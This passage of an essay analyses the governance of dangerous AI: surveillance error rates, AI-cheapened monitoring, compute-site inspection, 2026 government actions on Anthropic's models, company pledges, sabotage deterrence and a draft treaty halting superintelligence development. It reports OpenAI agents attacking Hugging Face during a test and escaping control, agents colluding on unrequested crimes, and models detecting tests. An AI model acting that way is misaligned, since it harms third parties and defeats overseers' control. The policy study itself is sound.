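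People harmed by a world government also could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out. Foragers left domineering neighbours, and Southeast Asian farmers fled to the hills, but under a world government everyone would live in something like Carneiro's closed Peruvian valleys, where the ruler could take more because people had nowhere else to go.

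Bostrom had made much the same points in 2005. When one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or serve as a model for its reformers, and none of this would happen under a bad singleton. He replied that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. That would help prevent stagnation, but it would protect much less against a tyrant, who could abolish the variety.

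Caplan also worries that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government, much as fascists and communists justified total control by claiming there was a grave danger. Bostrom replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Either could be right, and nobody has good estimates of the two risks they are comparing.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that oppression could create more of the attackers surveillance is meant to stop. If surveillance doubled their number, it would have to stop half of them just to leave the world as safe as before. The size of the effect is unknown, because his main example is fictional, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who betrays humanity after Red Guards kill her father. He would rather map possible technologies and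 locate the dangerous ones before anyone invents them, though such a map might also help an attacker decide what to build.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 plotters. Suppose a monitoring system flags 99% of them, or 7,920. The table shows how many innocent people the system would also flag.

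| Share of innocent people flagged each year | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even under that standard, the surveillance system could flag at most one innocent person in 10,000 a year. If it judged each person once a day, it could make only one such mistake in about 3.7 million judgments.

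In the Panopticon, though, an officer checks each alarm before anyone makes an arrest. Suppose the software flags one innocent person in 1,000, and the officers then clear 99% of the innocent people flagged and keep 99% of the flagged plotters under suspicion. About 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, or ten for each plotter. If each alarm took an hour to check, fewer than 5,000 full-time officers could check them all. This result assumes that the officers don't repeat the software's mistakes, but they might if they watched the same ambiguous video.

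Missed plotters are a harder problem, because surveillance is least reliable as protection against the most destructive inventions, which are also the best argument for it. In this example, about 160 of the 8,000 plotters get past either the software or the officers. The world could survive 160 people who could each destroy a building, but not one who could start a pandemic that killed billions. To prevent that, the system would have to miss fewer than one of the 8,000 on average, including any who had studied how it worked. Flagging people on weaker evidence would catch more plotters, but it would also flag more innocent people.

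### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has not seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who also found no strong trend. By one measure, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also warns against designing policy around extreme cases, and thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of governance as well as its new benefits.

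The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) expects the opposite trend. He argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and efficient and that people can always misuse it, so one person will eventually be able to destroy everything with few resources. He leaves out defences, which also improve. Hanson's objection is better evidence about the past than about the future, since a black ball could appear without any earlier trend. Hanson's post dates from 2018, too early to show whether recent AI has begun to change the pattern.

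Better defences might make surveillance unnecessary. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that Bostrom's argument threatens political liberty, and a comment on it suggests that very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered disease. According to a reply in the same discussion, Bostrom analyses universal surveillance but doesn't present it as the only remedy. This is correct, since he says that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. But he doubts that every danger has a defence, and there may be none against nuclear explosions.

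### AI has made watching cheaper

Governments have long been able to collect more recordings than their staff could watch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated the cost of having AI examine images from all 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units of data a model processes), and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Each camera would then cost about $315 a year, and all of them about $30 billion. Patel says a given level of AI capability becomes ten times cheaper every year, so the annual bill would fall to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

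At his starting price, one camera on each person would cost more than twice Bostrom's $140. After one more tenfold fall it would cost about $32, leaving $108 for the device, storage, sound and staff. But checking one frame every ten seconds could miss a lot, and checking every second would cost ten times as much. If the trend continues, Bostrom's price still looks attainable within a few years, at least for the software.

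As surveillance costs fall, law and custom matter more. In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for some kinds of surveillance of Americans. Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that the company lost its government contract over the dispute, which also led to a legal fight over its designation as a national security threat. OpenAI made its own deal with the department. An OpenAI researcher writes in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that both sides understand that OpenAI's models will not carry out domestic mass surveillance, even with data anyone can buy. The researcher welcomes outside scrutiny and notes that the public might never have heard of earlier overreach by the National Security Agency without Edward Snowden's leaks.

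AI may also help rulers stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a global government's constitution could last extremely long if the government had AI to identify dissenters and no other states to compete with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites research on facial recognition that found firms with government surveillance contracts increased their total software production by 48.6%. If repression can speed up technical progress, a closed regime may not fall behind as Caplan expects, even while it still has rivals.

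*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Rulers can't threaten an AI system into obedience, automation may leave many people unemployed and discontented, and the race for AI ties these states to the booms and busts of the world economy. The first point is the strongest, since a ruler who relies on AI police is safe only while the AI obeys. The second is less convincing. Kings often bargained with their subjects because they needed soldiers and revenue, and a ruler whose machines provided both would have less reason to care whether people were content.

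### Watching computing sites

An authority concerned only with advanced AI could monitor the places where developers train it, without monitoring the whole population. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Congolese armed groups could tax coltan at the mine because it was also hard to hide, whereas a plot between two people is easier to conceal, like gold. Several draft treaties provide for tracking the chips.

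If there were 10,000 large sites in the world and monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of them each year, inspectors would make 100 unnecessary visits. Monitoring everyone in the world with the same error rate would put 80 million people under suspicion. Inspectors would need to know only what a site was computing, which they could learn without listening to anyone's conversations. Such a system would be much less useful to a tyrant than the freedom tag, although control over all advanced AI would still bring great power.

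Watching large sites, however, works only against dangers that need them. It would not detect someone making a virus in a small laboratory. Against that danger, Bostrom suggests similarly narrow measures, such as background checks on staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine for making it. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and anyone who copies a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its training took. Inspectors would then have to watch more and smaller sites, which would be more like watching people.

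Even large sites are hard to inspect if the government that controls them keeps inspectors out. The states with the most advanced AI are among the hardest to force to let inspectors in.

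## Restraint among AI developers without an international authority

A government that would refuse foreign inspectors can still inspect the AI developers in its own country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to American law, and DeepSeek and Alibaba to Chinese law, so each government could restrain its developers much as kings restrained their nobles. But the United States and China are competing with each other, and no one has authority over both.

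Kings tolerated private armies partly because they needed those men for their wars. Each of the two rival states has a similar reason to let its AI developers race if it expects AI to decide the rivalry.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department and calls it unprecedented.

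The department used its power over exports. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned it that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method shown to it found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which the commerce secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

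A government can therefore stop a leading developer from selling a model with only a letter. But the order did not restrict what Anthropic could train, and it applied to no other company, so competitors could keep selling their models during those 18 days. Restraining one company may change who is ahead without suppressing the competition.

Earlier in June, Trump had also signed a more general executive order on government review of powerful models before their release. PPC Land (2026) reports that a draft gave the government 90 days for the review and the signed version gave it 30. One consultant attributed the delay in signing to industry objections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

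### Binding rules and a voluntary accord

Several governments have passed laws that apply to more than one developer. Some of these laws apply only when training uses more than a certain amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations involved.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties usually start at 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
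| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers of services to the Chinese public | Control content; services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and registration | Authorities can suspend the service |

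A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that California classifies as large. Hobbes would have called this a price rather than a punishment. The EU's penalties are much closer to punishment, because it can fine the same company about fifteen times as much and take its model off the market.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. China's rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they do not cover internal research. The European and American laws mostly require developers to examine their own risks and report on them, which gives officials information they would need to slow the race.

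The US government chose a voluntary national approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed.

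The accord has no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### Anthropic's promises

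Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy resembles the position of Hobbes's frightened man, who would keep the peace if he could trust his neighbour to do the same. That is reasonable for a company that thinks a less careful rival would take its place. But the promise now lapses when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

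Some of the pressure for more restraint came from employees, who published an open letter in July. The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development because AI systems were starting to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents could work together on crimes nobody had asked them to commit. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two would allow much better research on controlling such systems.

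His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including to the training process. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a new model, but not from a model that escapes control inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

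### What could hold a promise together

Evaluators make a company more likely to be caught if it breaks a promise. Suppose a company would gain 10 units by secretly breaking a promise, but would lose 40 in staff, customers and contracts if it were caught. It does better to keep the promise if the chance of being caught is above one in four. Evaluators who work in the building every day might well raise the chance that far. But if breaking the promise would give the company a lasting lead worth 50, even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

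The size of the loss depends on whether outsiders care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Medieval merchants paid their judges' fines for much the same reason. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company, though, and this kind of pressure works best for practices that rivals can easily copy.

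The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set this kind of example only by staying near the front of the race, which pushes others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has also taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. It will therefore soon have more people to answer to if it gives up revenue.

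Agreements among several companies are more fragile. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because one company's breach gives the others an excuse to break the promise too.

American law adds another difficulty, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging and would need the government's support. The government could enforce a truce among the developers, but for now they run some legal risk if they arrange one themselves.

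AI companies have a short and mixed record of restraint so far. They have moved fastest on letting outsiders monitor them, but have not yet agreed on a pace of development. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing legislation to require them, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

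### Deterrence by sabotage

A government can turn a promise between its companies into law, but rival governments have no common authority that could do the same for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence between governments that doesn't need one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

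The greatest concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" is a state that hands AI research over to AI. Its example is a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The state might then gain weapons that nobody could resist, or lose control of the system. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait to see which happened, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

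Hendrycks and his coauthors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the great powers' position and give an example of how attacks might escalate.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
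| Overt sabotage | Openly hacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening things unrelated to AI |

A large project would be hard to defend because a data centre needs cooling and a great deal of power, and its staff can be bribed or blackmailed. Building it underground would not keep out spies and hackers, and would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

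Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They want governments to make their escalation steps known, agree not to fortify data centres, and build them far from cities. They think the fear of sabotage also gives a state a reason to open its sites to inspection, so that it can show it is running ordinary services and not making a bid for dominance.

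### Detection, misjudgement and war

The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected in 2025 that the proposal lacks the clear red lines and visible weapons of nuclear deterrence. Outsiders can recognize a missile launch, but they may not be able to tell a training run meant to produce a dominant AI from one meant to produce a better chatbot.

Suppose 10 out of 200 large projects are dangerous, and a spy agency flags 9 of them. Suppose it also flags one in ten of the 190 harmless projects, or 19. If it sabotaged every project it flagged, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless. Inspection could reduce these errors, but a government that planned to cheat would have the most reason to refuse inspection.

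A government must also decide when to act. Suppose there is a probability q that a rival's project will do it 100 units of harm, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this harm and a 20% chance of starting a war that does it another 100 units. On average, sabotage then prevents 50q units of harm and causes 20, so it is worthwhile if q is above 0.4. If the rival will soon have copies of its model in several places, the chance of success might fall to 25%, and q would have to be above 0.8. A government that believes q is 0.5 should therefore sabotage the project now or not at all, so it has little time to check its estimate.

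Secrecy makes misjudgement more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a faulty chip learns nothing from the attack. A developer may also mistake a faulty chip for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

The paper's precedents are also less encouraging than they look. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, but neither attack took place. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it went on enriching uranium. These cases suggest that states are more willing to sabotage a weaker country than to attack a strong one.

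Like a feud, deterrence by sabotage relies on the injured party to do the punishing, and each punishment may provoke another. Published escalation steps would partly serve the same purpose as a feud's rules about who may take revenge and on whom. But a saboteur would be punishing a rival for what it might do, often without admitting the sabotage, whereas a Nuer killer did not hide the killing and the dead man's kin were avenging something that had already happened. There is also no accepted payment that would settle the dispute.

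The best argument for the proposal is that states may spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. If they do, clear limits and remote data centres would make the result less dangerous. It is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined great power, or that two nuclear states could repeatedly sabotage each other's projects without a war.

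### The United States and China start talking

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted to slow down in September 2026. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and did not want a slowdown to cost the United States its lead. A truce on those terms would require China to accept staying behind.

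After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel would be useful even between governments that intend to keep racing. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake it for an American attack. A prompt American warning could prevent retaliation if the Chinese government believed it. It might not, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same warning.

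Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the direct channel.

Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which could leave out a great deal. It also quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President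 Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers more, but nobody has announced a way to check it.

The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global AI rules at the wider meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

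On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that China threatened countermeasures. Like the order to Anthropic, the rule holds back one competitor. It may slow China's developers, but it also gives China a reason to build its own chips and to doubt American talk of shared safety.

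The two countries do have some of the cross-cutting ties that Gluckman thought restrained feuds. American farmers want to sell to China, and both governments want to prolong a trade truce that expires in January 2027. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a new military working group on preventing crises first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But China suspended an existing hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to reopen it until November 2023.

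## Proposals for an international authority over AI development

One of the most detailed plans for slowing AI development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, could kill everyone if somebody builds it before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft treaty would halt the race to build it, possibly for decades.

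They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two powers to lead a coalition that nearly every other country joins.

### What the draft treaty would ban

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
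| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve it beforehand and monitor it; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would apply to training that uses at least a tenth of the computing at which the EU's stricter duties usually begin. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

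Inspectors can't count FLOP from outside a building, so the treaty also controls chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared, monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move the small ones into larger facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

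At first, inspectors would need continuous access to the sites. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

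The treaty's third restriction covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited research. Work on a single application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

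### Two rulers with vetoes

The treaty's highest body is an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can add more members. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore these suggestions. Any amendment the council agrees on takes effect for everyone.

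The draft treaty would come close to giving most countries a ruler, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between the two limits, wherever it took place. The United States and China would have no ruler above them. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. To compensate, the draft allows each power to check on the other with its own intelligence services and gives both everything the technical body learns.

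A country with a complaint would first ask the suspect for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer doesn't satisfy the complaining country, the council could order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft calls the last step "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres.

Any member with credible evidence can take this last step on its own. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council reviews the attack afterwards. Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. Between the two leading powers, this is still self-help, though under written rules, and the promise not to retaliate is probably the least believable part of the treaty.

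A country can leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are hard to enforce, and mention that the two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, giving each leverage over the other.

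### Twenty-eight ways to check on researchers

Research is harder to monitor than chips because much of it happens in people's heads and on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, though five of them are not verification in the usual sense. Eight of the 28 target secret projects, twelve target declared organizations, and five target declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

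Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying would work best against secret projects. For declared companies, he favours software that reads their code and flags banned research without showing trade secrets to an inspector. He also wants inspectors to check large training runs for new methods, since someone who made a discovery on a small hidden cluster would want to use it on a big one.

Several of the other measures look weak, partly by his own account:

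| Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Several employees sign statements that no banned research is under way | A competent cheat can arrange false signatures |
| Lie detectors | Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening |
| Tests for unexplained improvements in models | Inspectors can't test a secret model, and some models can tell when they are being tested |
| Chips that run only approved models | Similar locks on films and software have a poor record |

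The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong legal precedent for surprise inspections. It lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

### A joint laboratory or an inspectorate

Other designs would let development continue. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Member states would run a single secure laboratory, share its benefits and ban everyone else from building advanced AI.

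The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates its developers properly. Members could refuse imports made with AI from countries that failed the check. In September 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was promoting a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The leaders of Norway and Finland published a two-page proposal for worldwide oversight around the same time.

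| | Treaty to halt development | Joint laboratory | Inspection or standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build more capable AI | Nobody, until it is safe | The laboratory | Any developer that meets the standards |
| What the authority must detect | Large training runs and banned research | The same, outside the laboratory | Countries with poor rules or enforcement |
| What a country gives up | Progress in general-purpose AI | Its own leading projects | Some control over its regulations |

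A joint laboratory would remove the competition between projects, but its members would compete over who ran it. It would also need almost as much policing as a complete halt, because every rival project would be illegal. If its own system escaped control, ending the competition between projects would have achieved little. The laboratory's main advantage is that governments might give up their own projects more readily for a share in a common one than for nothing.

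An inspectorate requires the least of governments and is therefore the easiest to create. Scher and colleagues object that no standards body knows how to make superintelligence safe, so none could write an adequate standard. This objection is good if superintelligence is close and very dangerous, but weaker for present harms such as AI-assisted hacking, where inspectors could at least check whether companies secure their systems and report accidents. Governments could also adopt the designs in sequence. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with openness and confidence-building, and list an internationally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

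### Is the race a trust dilemma?

How much force any of these authorities would need depends on what the two powers want. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that each would prefer mutual restraint to winning. They start from the usual case for racing, which assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could defeat any army, even one with nuclear weapons. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Such a system could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

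They illustrate the danger with an American government that thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. The government considers either outcome a total disaster. If avoiding disaster is all it cares about, it will race, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make waiting the better choice.

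Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has the 2 and the 0 swapped, but the argument works only in this order.) Each side races only if it expects the other to race, like the frightened man in the first section's game, who attacks only if he expects an attack.

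If q is the chance that the rival races, the expected payoff is 10(1 − q) for holding back and 2(1 − q) + q for racing. Holding back is better if q is below about 89%. This result depends heavily on the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. The table shows how the result changes with that payoff when the others stay the same.

| Value of racing alone | Hold back without any penalty if q is below | Average penalty needed even if the rival is sure to hold back |
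|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | None |
| 9 | 50% | None |
| 12 | Never | More than 2 |
| 20 | Never | More than 10 |

In the first two rows, the authority can keep the peace by showing each side that the other is keeping its word. It doesn't have to be strong enough to hurt either side, and it can still work if its inspectors miss some violations. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement. In the last two rows, the sides are rivals who would cheat even if they trusted each other completely, so inspection helps only if somebody can punish the cheating it finds.

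Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who say that superintelligence would make its owner invincible and that America must therefore build it first. It is less persuasive to a president who expects AI to bring wealth and military strength gradually. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems look alike and governments will use AI everywhere. They want a treaty that covers only superintelligence.

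Nobody knows at what point AI becomes superintelligent, so Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the amount of computing used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their treaty would therefore also stop companies from training ordinary new models above that limit, which governments value. A government could sincerely fear superintelligence and still think its next model was safe, useful and worth breaking the treaty to train.

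### Better algorithms

The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two thirds a year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and 10²² in a little over eight. By then somebody with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

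This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress also slowed to a tenth of its former speed, the first drop, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴, would take about 42 years.

That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers who continued might be the most determined, and many of their experiments would be small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. The treaty would let anyone own that many without monitoring.

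AI systems could also do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was unclear whether existing models could help much with building superintelligence, so their draft mainly controls training. A year later, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use finished models, which is more intrusive than controlling training and requires finding nearly every chip.

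### Secret projects

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The next table lists the draft's estimates of how hard chips are to find and the time those chips would need to reach the training limit. The times are based on the draft's assumed efficiency for 16 H100s.

| H100-equivalent chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy, from their size and power use | 3 hours |
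| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years |

A government could therefore break the limit with a cluster that inspectors might never find. But companies have already trained dozens of models beyond that limit, so breaking it would not by itself produce anything new. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 hidden chips more than three years. Small secret projects are a serious danger mainly if algorithms keep improving.

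The people who know about a secret project could also expose it. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, at least one person in a group of 500 will almost certainly do so that year. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and with 10 it is under 10%. If AI systems replaced most of the staff, few people would be left to report anything.

The draft tries to raise that 1% by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and requiring governments not to punish them. Large rewards might also help. An American scheme for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a scientist who exposes a secret military programme risks much harsher punishment than a banker who exposes fraud. The United States charged Edward Snowden with espionage, and China is unlikely to be more lenient.

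### Punishing a nuclear power

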